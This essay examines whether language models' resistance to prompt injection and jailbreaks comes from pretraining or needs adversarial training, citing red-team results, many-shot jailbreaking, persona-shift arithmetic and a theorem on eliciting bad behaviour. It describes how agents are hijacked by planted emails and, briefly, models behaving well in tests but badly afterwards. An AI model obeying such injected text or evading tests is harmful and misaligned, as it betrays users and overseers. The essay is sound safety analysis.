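# Whether resistance to adversarial inputs comes from pretraining or has to be trained in

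## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. Companies build assistants on these models, and the assistants now answer questions, handle email and operate web browsers for their users. People can make an assistant misbehave with text written for that purpose, which researchers call an adversarial input. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI staged against its own browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the attacker's email, mistakes the instruction for a legitimate one and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

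A well-behaved agent would read the same email, ignore the instruction and write the reply. One explanation is that this ability comes mostly from pretraining. Human writing contains many examples of con artists, phishing emails and people who saw through them, so a capable model may already recognise such an email and need little or no further training or prompting to resist it. The other explanation is that the ability appears only where a developer has looked for tricks that work and trained the model on them, because training to predict text does not penalise a model for falling for a trick. Both explanations concern robustness, which means keeping to the intended behaviour even when an adversary chooses the input.

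### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, defines pretraining as the stage where a model learns general patterns from unlabelled data. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled role.

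Everything after pretraining is post-training. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as an example. Developers fine-tune the base model on a small set of ideal answers, collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests, is also part of post-training.

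A base model has not been trained to follow a developer's rules. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used 200 harmful requests to attack successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. Within ten queries per request, each of their three attack methods got the base version to comply with every request. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the three methods succeeded on 31%, 42% and 50% of requests. Since the base version refused so little, the claim that resistance comes from pretraining has to mean that pretraining supplies something later stages can easily turn into resistance.

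### Attacks, and how to count them

A jailbreak is an adversarial input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, who hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page, a file or the email above. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to a design in which language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may follow instructions in text it should only summarise. They compare the resulting attacks to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

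A threat model describes what an attacker knows and controls, and what resources they have. Someone who plants an email controls a single document and may never learn how the agent responded. The automated attacker that OpenAI built for its own tests could try each draft of an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning, and revise the draft before choosing a final version. An agent that resists the person with one email may still fail against the automated attacker. Researchers call an attack adaptive when somebody designs or optimises it against the particular defence under test.

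The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission, because participants could try several drafts before submitting one.

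### Average case and worst case

Pretraining minimises an average. Write *x* for a stretch of text, *y* for the token that follows it, *θ* for the model's adjustable parameters, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives *y* a lower probability. With *D* as the distribution that the training text comes from, the developer is looking for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta; x, y)\,\big]$$

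where the 𝔼 stands for the expected value, that is, the average over *D*. Robustness is a different target. Let *A(x)* be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to put in the place of *x*, and let *y* now be the correct behaviour, which the attacker's meddling should not change (in the example, writing the out-of-office reply). The target becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

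Average loss and worst-case loss differ in how much a rare input counts. Suppose that some odd wording hijacks an agent every time, and that it turns up by chance in one email out of a million. It adds only a millionth of a failure to the average, so minimising the average puts almost no pressure on the model to change. The worst-case loss counts it as a failure on every email that an attacker could have written, because the attacker will choose that wording. A model's average loss can therefore keep falling while its worst-case loss hardly changes. But both losses may fall together if a model that predicts text better also has a better grasp of what an email is and who is entitled to give orders. The formulas don't determine which of these happens, so only experiments can settle it.

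For language, nobody can compute that inner maximum, because *A(x)* contains every message an outsider might write. As a practical substitute, developers use adversarial training. They search for successful attacks, either themselves or using models, and then train the model on those attacks with the correct behaviour as the target. The search covers a small part of *A(x)*, so the model's resistance depends heavily on whether the training generalises to attacks that nobody found.

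### Repeated attempts and the attacker's cost

Attackers can try again. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on leading models often failed once, yet success climbed to nearly 100% with repetition. The arithmetic is simple if each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

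$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Take an attack that works 0.5% of the time and repeat it 200 times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves the attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 0.5% is a realistic figure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured exactly that for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of prompt injections, and 0.2% against its successor, Opus 5, in July 2026. (The company has since described Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same benchmark.)

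Real attempts are not independent, for several reasons that have opposing effects. One is that some targets are much harder than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on repeated jailbreak attempts and found that the formula held for each harmful request taken alone but not for the average over requests. The average success rate rose far more slowly, because a minority of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. Suppose that nine of ten scenarios can never be broken and the tenth is broken in 5% of attempts. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but after 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken 10% of them rather than 63%.

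Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 gave results much like the invented case. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, optimised directly on the test scenarios, had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use tasks. With the model reasoning before it acted and no extra filters, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. It broke one, where roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded. On another Gray Swan test, the success rate against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, also rose more slowly with repeated attempts than independence would predict. The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would predict about 99% for a hundred.

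The simple formula, which treats attempts as independent, does fit an attacker who changes target every time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates this case from repeated attempts on one target: if each attempt is a fresh attack on a randomly drawn target, every attempt has the same overall chance of success. A spammer who sends 200 different messages to 200 different people's agents is close to this case. Attackers can also learn, since someone who sees why the twelfth attempt failed can write a better thirteenth. But repeated attempts on a live product make it more likely that someone notices, as Anthropic points out.

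A single success rate doesn't show how much effort it takes to break a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and one that refuses nine attempts and complies on the tenth. Both score 100% if the measure is whether an attacker succeeds within ten tries. They prefer a measure from computer security called the work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system, and they count it in arithmetic operations. Against the final version of Tulu 3, an attack with ready-made templates needed about 26 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, while a search that used the model's internal gradients needed about 504 trillion. An attacker who can choose will use the method that needs the least computation, so a model's robustness should be judged by the easiest attack that works against it.

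Developers now describe their aims in similar terms. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved and wants to keep making it harder to exploit. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. It is therefore useful to ask how much pretraining increases the effort required for the easiest successful attack, and how much training on attacks adds.

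### Three things "it comes from pretraining" can mean

People who trace robustness to pretraining may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

- **Default.** Capable models resist manipulation without anyone aiming at it. Pretrain on enough text, turn the result into an assistant in the ordinary way, and robustness arrives with everything else. If so, more capable models should be harder to attack whoever built them.
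- **Latent.** Pretraining leaves a model able to resist, but the ability stays idle until something brings it out: time to reason before acting, a warning in the instructions, or ordinary post-training that contains no attacks. Some versions lean on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The natural test is to keep the model fixed and change only the reasoning or the instructions.
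- **Chosen data.** Developers can put resistance into a model by selecting or writing its pretraining text. Here the test is to train two models that differ in that text and in nothing else, and then attack both.

The claim opposed to all of these is that training on attacks is necessary, and that without it no amount of capability, prompting or carefully chosen pretraining data will make a model resist an adaptive attacker. One robust model that had never trained on attacks would refute this claim. A weaker version is that attack training adds more robustness per dollar than the alternatives do. That version could be true even if such a model existed, and it is probably the one a developer needs to know about.

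Robustness comes without deliberate effort only if the default claim is true. If resistance is latent, someone has to decide to draw it out and work out how. Choosing pretraining data to build resistance is as deliberate as attack training, and the two overlap, since a pretraining document that shows an attack and the right response is very nearly an example of adversarial training. A finding that pretraining data matters would therefore not support waiting for more capable models to solve the problem. Nor would the success of attack training show that pretraining contributed nothing, since attack training starts from a pretrained model and may work quickly because of what the model learned in pretraining.

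Testing a finished product can't show whether its resistance came from pretraining or later training. Anthropic exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning and rewards it for refusing to comply. OpenAI trains its browser agent on attacks found by its automated attacker. If one of these agents ignores an injected instruction, pretraining and this later training may both have contributed.

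### Where the debate began

In March 2023, Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the safety community had "often assumed" robustness would be "solved naturally" as systems grew more capable and general. They argued against relying on this default claim. Beyond product security, they were mainly concerned about plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Many of these plans use helper models to train or check a main model, and a main model rewarded for a helper's approval is under pressure to find inputs that fool the helper.

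Their doubt rested mostly on past results. To their knowledge, no machine learning system with a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. Nearly a decade of work on image classifiers had brought modest gains and often reduced accuracy on ordinary images, a loss they called a robustness tax. Members of the group had also beaten a superhuman Go program with an adversary trained against it, so superhuman skill did not guarantee robustness. Language models were more general but still exploitable, even after adversarial training. They added that human-level intelligence does not suffice, since cult members have lost their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives, although humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them. They also argued that advances in machine learning tend to help attackers as well as defenders.

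The track record is slightly out of date. Claude Opus 5 would not pass the 2023 test, because an attack succeeded in one of its 14 scenarios. But Anthropic reports that the same kind of attacker succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. Attacks still work, but after this rapid improvement they take many more attempts.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also gives reasons to hope that AI systems will become more robust. Greater capability often improves robustness, and pretraining makes image classifiers harder to attack. Many known failures look like incompetence, so a system that properly understood its task might stop failing in these ways. The authors found this argument plausible but remained "deeply uncertain". A new algorithmic idea might also help. Once much of the economy runs on AI, spending on defence could rival all of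 today's spending on information security, and AI systems could do part of the research. The authors drew a parallel with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for a very long time until modern ciphers such as AES, adopted in 2001, gave defenders the advantage.

They then estimated the odds of solving robustness. They set a low bar, counting it as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They gave 20% to a solution before transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy), 45% to a solution afterwards, and 35% to no solution ever. They also proposed comparing how fast robustness and capability improve with scale, which could change these estimates. The gap between average and worst-case performance widens as models grow if robustness improves more slowly than capability, and eventually closes if it improves faster. In 2023 they knew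 of no quantitative scaling law for robustness.

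## What pretraining teaches about manipulation, and how an attacker can use it

Gleave and colleagues doubted that robustness would come by itself, citing mostly past failures. Each side also has a more direct argument, based on what a model gains by predicting text well.

### Why pretraining might be enough

The argument for pretraining goes like this:

1. Human writing is full of scams and manipulation, and of wary people who saw through them.
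2. A model cannot predict such writing well unless it can work out how a wary person would respond.
3. Post-training picks out a wary and principled character of this kind as the assistant.
4. So the assistant resists manipulation, including tricks it has never met.

The first premise holds for tricks that work on people, and less well for tricks that only work on machines. The forged email that fooled OpenAI's browser agent is a very old kind of trick. But attackers can also use a computer search to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request, and novels about con artists don't describe anything like that. The web does now contain plenty of writing about attacks on chatbots, though.

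As for the second premise, a good predictor must also model the people who fall for manipulation. In an account of a successful scam, pretraining rewards a model as much for predicting the victim's next words as it would for predicting a sceptic's, so it teaches both characters without favouring the wary one. A model might also predict exactly how a wary person in a story would behave, yet fail to recognise the same kind of manipulation in its own conversation.

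The third premise is probably the weakest. Most post-training examples are ordinary requests. A wary assistant and a gullible one will give much the same recipe for pasta, so rewarding a good recipe doesn't favor either. Training on plainly harmful requests favors an assistant that refuses over one that will do anything, but not over one that refuses until somebody tells it a convincing story. Training for helpfulness could even make an assistant more gullible, since obliging people are often easier to con.

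Finally, the conclusion follows only if the assistant stays in character. If text in the conversation can change which character the model produces, an attacker can try to write text that does so.

### Why it might not be

The argument on the other side also has four steps:

1. Pretraining weights each input by how often it occurs.
2. Attacks that come from a deliberate search almost never occur in ordinary text.
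3. So pretraining puts almost no penalty on failing on them.
4. So a model will fail on such attacks unless somebody trains it on them.

The first premise is true by definition, since pretraining minimises average loss. But how often an input occurs doesn't alone determine how well a model handles it. A capable model can add two large numbers that have never appeared together in print, because what it learned from other sums carries over. The ability to recognise a con may carry over to new cases in the same way.

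The second premise is clearly right about gibberish but shakier about attacks in plain language, where the wording may be new but the type of attack is very common. Someone who has read about a thousand forged instructions from the boss can recognize a new one.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step alone, because the lack of a penalty for a failure doesn't mean the failure exists. The argument also needs the claim that any model nobody has hardened will fail on some of the enormous number of possible inputs, and that an attacker can find one of those inputs with manageable effort and expense. The record that Gleave and colleagues described supports this claim, but it covers past systems, and the pattern could change.

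The same argument may also count against adversarial training, which covers only the attacks that somebody found, so attacks that nobody found have no weight there either. Anyone who expects adversarial training to help against new attacks already believes that resistance can generalise beyond the training examples, so they can't rule out on principle that resistance learned in pretraining does too. The two sides disagree about how far a model generalises from stories about manipulation to the assistant's own conduct, and from known attacks to unknown ones.

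### Refusal in base models

If pretraining gives a model a wary character, some sign of it should appear before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models built from them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

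Kissane and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes from text as it works towards the next token. They averaged the activations over 32 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusal. Adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely.

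They took this vector from each chat model and added it to the matching base model, which had no chat training. The base models then refused over 88% of the harmful requests. Removing the vector from the Qwen and Gemma base models stopped nearly all of their refusals. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism already present in the base model.

The base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their training data. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and its answers soon spread over the web, so a model trained on more recent text may just be copying the results of another company's safety training. LLaMA 1's web text dates from before that release, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, which suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

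But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own vector often produced an "incompetent refusal", Kissane and colleagues' term for a reply that the model doesn't understand or can't help. Removing the vector did not stop the base model from refusing. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the missing chatbot text or to LLaMA 1 being a generally weaker model.

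According to the discussion under the article, Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a documented collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, although many of these were again incompetent refusals. The discussion also included a fact that weakens the results for the newer models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and worked examples of following instructions. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, two of the three "base" models had already been through something close to safety training.

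A follow-up, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), moved vectors the other way, from base models to finished ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful prompts, and the finished assistant refused 98%. Removing the assistant's own refusal vector cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's vector cut it only to 95%. A similar vector for telling true statements from false ones transferred almost perfectly. The two studies can both be right if the assistant relies on a mostly new refusal vector that the base model also responds to. In that case, pretraining supplied a good deal of the knowledge behind a refusal, and post-training built much of the mechanism.

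These experiments used harmful but direct requests, with no adversary, and a model that refuses a direct request can still comply with a cleverer one. Tulu 3 was built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base model that refused about a fifth of direct requests, and it complied with every request when Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked it. So base models refuse some harmful requests, but an attacker can get past that refusal with very little effort.

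### Choosing a character

Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% came from a description of who was speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic in February, builds a general account of assistants on effects like this. It compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. In this account, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

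The persona selection model has three parts. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including several hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then raises the weight of the personas that would have given the rewarded answer and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. The objection about the pasta recipe follows from the second part, because an example doesn't change the relative weights of two personas that predict the same answer.

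Much of the evidence comes from training that unexpectedly changes behavior outside the trained task. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This side effect went away when they changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. We would expect this if training gives evidence about a character, since a programmer who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in models' activations that separates assistant-like characters from others. The same direction exists in the base models, where it is associated with helpful, professional humans. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model away from the assistant end of this axis.

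This is decent evidence that personas matter, but much weaker evidence that the selected persona resists attack. Skilled manipulators do fool human professionals, and a faithful copy of a helpful professional would be just as gullible. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, which would change the characters available to the model, but their goal is good character in general rather than resistance to attack.

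Marks and colleagues explain two kinds of attack differently. In a many-shot jailbreak, an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On their account, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything, so the model continues the pattern. The other kind of attack uses gibberish strings found by algorithmic search. They think such a string exploits a bug in the underlying model, and they doubt that the model treats the string as evidence of a more compliant character. The string makes the reply begin compliantly, which makes a compliant continuation likely.

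If they are right, a wary persona gives little protection against the second kind of attack, which doesn't depend on persuasion. This fits the argument against pretraining quite well. The first kind does work through the persona, and we can do some arithmetic on it.

### How context changes the odds

Suppose that a model's output is a mixture of what several personas would write. Before the conversation starts, each persona has a weight, and these weights are the prior. As text comes in, the model shifts weight towards the personas that make the text more probable. For two personas, one resistant (*r*) and one compliant (*c*), Bayes' rule gives the odds after the attacker's sentences *x*₁ to *xₙ*:

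$$\frac{P(c\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(r\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(r)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{P(x_i\mid r,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. Each later fraction, called a likelihood ratio, measures how much better one persona predicts a sentence than the other does.

Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the resistant persona, and each sentence from the attacker doubles the odds of the compliant one. After *n* sentences, the odds of the compliant persona are 2ⁿ to 99. They become even at *n* = log₂ 99, or about 6.6, so seven sentences are enough to make the compliant persona more likely. If further post-training raises the prior odds to 9,999 to 1, about a hundredfold increase, the odds become even at log₂ 9,999, or about 13.3, so the attacker needs 14 sentences.

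| Attacker's sentences | Chance of the compliant persona, starting at 99 to 1 | Chance of the compliant persona, starting at 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 13 | 99% | 45% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 87% |

The second model is a hundred times safer than the first on ordinary inputs, but it resists this attacker only twice as long. A better prior helps so little because each sentence from the attacker multiplies the odds, so the attacker needs only 3.3 more sentences to offset each tenfold improvement in the prior.

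The most important assumption is that each sentence doubles the odds. If each sentence raised the odds by only 10%, the attacker would need about 48 sentences against the first model and 97 against the second. If the sentences carried no evidence, no number of them would work. So a developer gains much more by reducing the likelihood ratio than by only improving the prior.

A record of the assistant complying is evidence about the assistant, which is presumably why many-shot attackers invent the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions. Real refusals can work against the attacker in the same way, since each one is evidence for the resistant persona. It's less clear that the attacker's own sentences are evidence about the assistant. When a con artist in a story keeps talking, readers learn about the con artist, and the intended victim may well grow more suspicious.

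The example also assumes that evidence adds up without fading. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They filled prompts with up to 128 invented exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist would. The model's answers barely moved at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off, much as in the table. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. The researchers fitted a version of the formula in which evidence grows as a power of that number, with an exponent below one, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. In their account, a steering vector changes the prior, and its effect adds to that of the examples.

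The prior gives more protection when each additional sentence adds less evidence. If the exponent is one half, for example, the number of doublings is the square root of the number of sentences. The attacker then needs 44 sentences to overcome odds of 99 to 1 and 177 to overcome odds of 9,999 to 1, so the same post-training now forces the attacker to write about four times as many sentences.

Some evidence suggests that post-training acts mainly on the prior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought that behaviour back. They also trained small models on artificial data from five known sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. Light fine-tuning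 mostly changed how much weight the models gave each source and left their knowledge of each one in place. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this weighting shifted.

Across seven finished models of between 1 and 405 billion parameters, formulas with no Bayesian content fitted about as well as the Bayesian ones, so the fit does not prove that language models follow Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues say that they have not shown the models to be Bayesian learners. The arithmetic above is best treated as a rough model of one family of attacks.

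### A theorem about any behaviour with some probability left

In April 2023, before most of these experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of the same result. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

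$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight α of the bad part is greater than zero.
- The bad part keeps an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever text comes before.
- The two parts never become hard to tell apart. On text that the bad part has written, each further sentence favours the bad part over the good part by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

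Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof builds the prompt from sentences drawn from the bad part. Each one is evidence for that part, so the mixture shifts towards it until the model behaves as the bad part would. The worked example fits the formula if β is log 2. With α at 1 in 100 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 12 sentences, and with α at 1 in 10,000 it gives about 19. These are larger than the example's 7 and 13 because the theorem requires nearly complete misbehaviour, while the example required only even odds.

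Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer puts instructions for good behaviour at the start, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the attacker works through a conversation, the model's good replies work against the attack, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer samples several answers and shows the best, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. All three force the attacker to write more, but none makes the attack impossible.

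How much this means for real models depends on whether they contain such a bad part, and the second and third assumptions are quite demanding. A model that usually returned to good behaviour after a bad sentence, however many bad sentences had come before, might sometimes misbehave but would have no persistent bad part for the attacker to bring out. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts of a real model, so as a stand-in they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Text from this copy made the original chat model behave badly after roughly three sentences, about as many as their estimates of α and β implied. This makes the mechanism believable for behaviours like disagreeableness, which they tested, but it is less informative about requests that a developer has intensively trained a model to refuse.

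The theorem also allows prompts of any length, while real models have a limit, and it doesn't cover filters outside the model. It doesn't support either side of the debate about pretraining. If adversarial training leaves a persistent bad part with some weight, the theorem applies to the trained model just as it applies to a base model. Training on attacks might remove that part or reduce β.

Ordinary safety training may raise β. Wolf and colleagues estimated β for the chat model at about five times its value for the pretrained model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. In the worked example, suppose that post-training raises the prior odds against bad behaviour from 99 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, but also makes each attacking sentence quadruple the odds of bad behaviour instead of doubling them. The attacker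 still needs seven sentences, despite the hundredfold improvement in the prior odds. The evidence for the conjecture comes from stand-ins and covers two behaviours, and they leave the question open.

### Many examples in one prompt

The many-shot jailbreak let researchers measure these two quantities separately on commercial models. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put up to several hundred invented exchanges, or shots, into one prompt, followed by the real request. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five shots but worked consistently with 256. About 128 shots were enough to make every model they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answers to questions about malevolent personality traits.

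One of their results fits the idea that a prompt gives evidence about a character. The attack failed when the real request concerned deception and all the examples concerned discrimination. It worked as well as usual when the examples came from every harmful category except deception. An assistant that complies with many kinds of harmful request looks more likely to comply with anything than an assistant that complies with only one kind.

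For *n* shots, Anil and colleagues found that the model's reluctance followed a power law, with *s* as the exponent (their own symbol is α):

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\ \text{shots})\big]=C\,n^{-s}+K$$

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, so it falls as the attack gets stronger. If *K* is zero, plotting both axes on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. *C* sets the line's intercept, which reflects how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer at the start. The exponent *s* sets the slope, which reflects how fast added examples make a harmful answer more likely. Raising *C* means an attacker needs more shots, while reducing *s* to zero would make extra shots useless.

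They found that ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. They then trained on the attack itself, using prompts of up to ten shots with harmless answers as the target, and tested on prompts of up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt gave the same result on a smaller version of Claude 2.0.

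A higher intercept is still worth having. If *K* is zero and *s* is one half, doubling *C* means the attacker needs four times as many shots, and with a smaller *s* the factor is larger. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model that can only read short prompts. But they also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of shots needed, so an attacker can undo some of the developer's gain.

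Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger exponent, so they needed fewer examples before they complied. This counts against the claim that robustness arrives by default. Models learn ordinary tasks from examples according to similar power laws, and larger models often learn those better too, so the attack seems to exploit a useful ability that improves with scale. However, the results come from one model family of 2023 and are limited evidence of how later training has changed the trend. There was also a hint of latent resistance. With 205 shots, putting a written warning before and after the prompt cut the attack success rate on deception requests from 61% to 2%.

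The finding about the slope didn't hold up in the next experiment. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. (Panickssery also worked on the earlier study.) They tested attacks of up to 48 shots from four sets of examples, two of them from sources not used in training. Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four sets and roughly eliminated it on some. On prompts that elicited insults from the original model, the slope went from −0.013 to about zero. At 48 shots the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned one almost never complied. The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before.

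The length of the training attacks may explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks ranging from eight shots to 49 or more, so nearly all of their tests fell within the lengths used in training. Their result shows that training on an attack can change how strongly a model responds to it, and that the change carries over to harmful questions from new sources, but not that it carries over to much longer attacks. On one set of harmful questions, the attack still grew somewhat stronger as shots were added. From that trend, Ackerman and Panickssery project that it would start to work on the fine-tuned model at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they used, but by 2024 some commercial models could take in ten million tokens.

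## Whether recognising an attack leads a model to resist it

Some versions of the case for pretraining assume that a model which knows what it is and can spot manipulation will act on that knowledge. Researchers often discuss such knowledge under the single heading of situational awareness, but it involves at least four abilities:

- knowing that one is an AI model
- telling the user's text from an outsider's
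- recognising an attack
- recognising a test

A model can have any of these abilities and still not resist. For example, the agent that finds an email asking for a resignation letter may recognise that it is an AI model, and so find an email addressed to "any AI reading this" more relevant. It may recognise that the request came from the email, but assume that the user wants it to handle requests in the inbox. It may recognise the attack and warn the user, but still send the letter. Or it may suspect a test and send the letter because nobody will really lose a job.

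Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, use a narrower definition of situational awareness. A model has it if it knows how developers build and test models like itself, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine that Brad Pitt has lost his memory. He could read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine and not take it, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. The definition doesn't include recognising outsiders' text or attacks. They were mainly worried that a model with situational awareness could behave well in safety tests and badly afterwards.

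### How much of this pretraining supplies

Researchers disagree about whether predicting text rewards a model for knowing what it is. Skeptics argue that people wrote most of the training text about other things, and that knowing it is a language model doesn't help a model predict the next word of a recipe. Pretraining also never scores a model on whether its statements about itself are true.

Berglund and colleagues give some reasons, which they call speculative, why pretraining might still produce self-knowledge. Suppose the training data includes a paper saying that the developers who compiled that data removed any document sharing 2,000 tokens with another. A model that knew the paper was about its own training data could infer, after 1,999 matching tokens, that the next one must differ. But the model might learn this pattern from many examples first, in which case self-knowledge would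 not improve its predictions. Berglund and colleagues also think self-knowledge could appear without improving prediction. For a model with detailed knowledge of the world, "I am a language model" may be the simplest explanation for why its text comes mostly from American websites of the 2020s.

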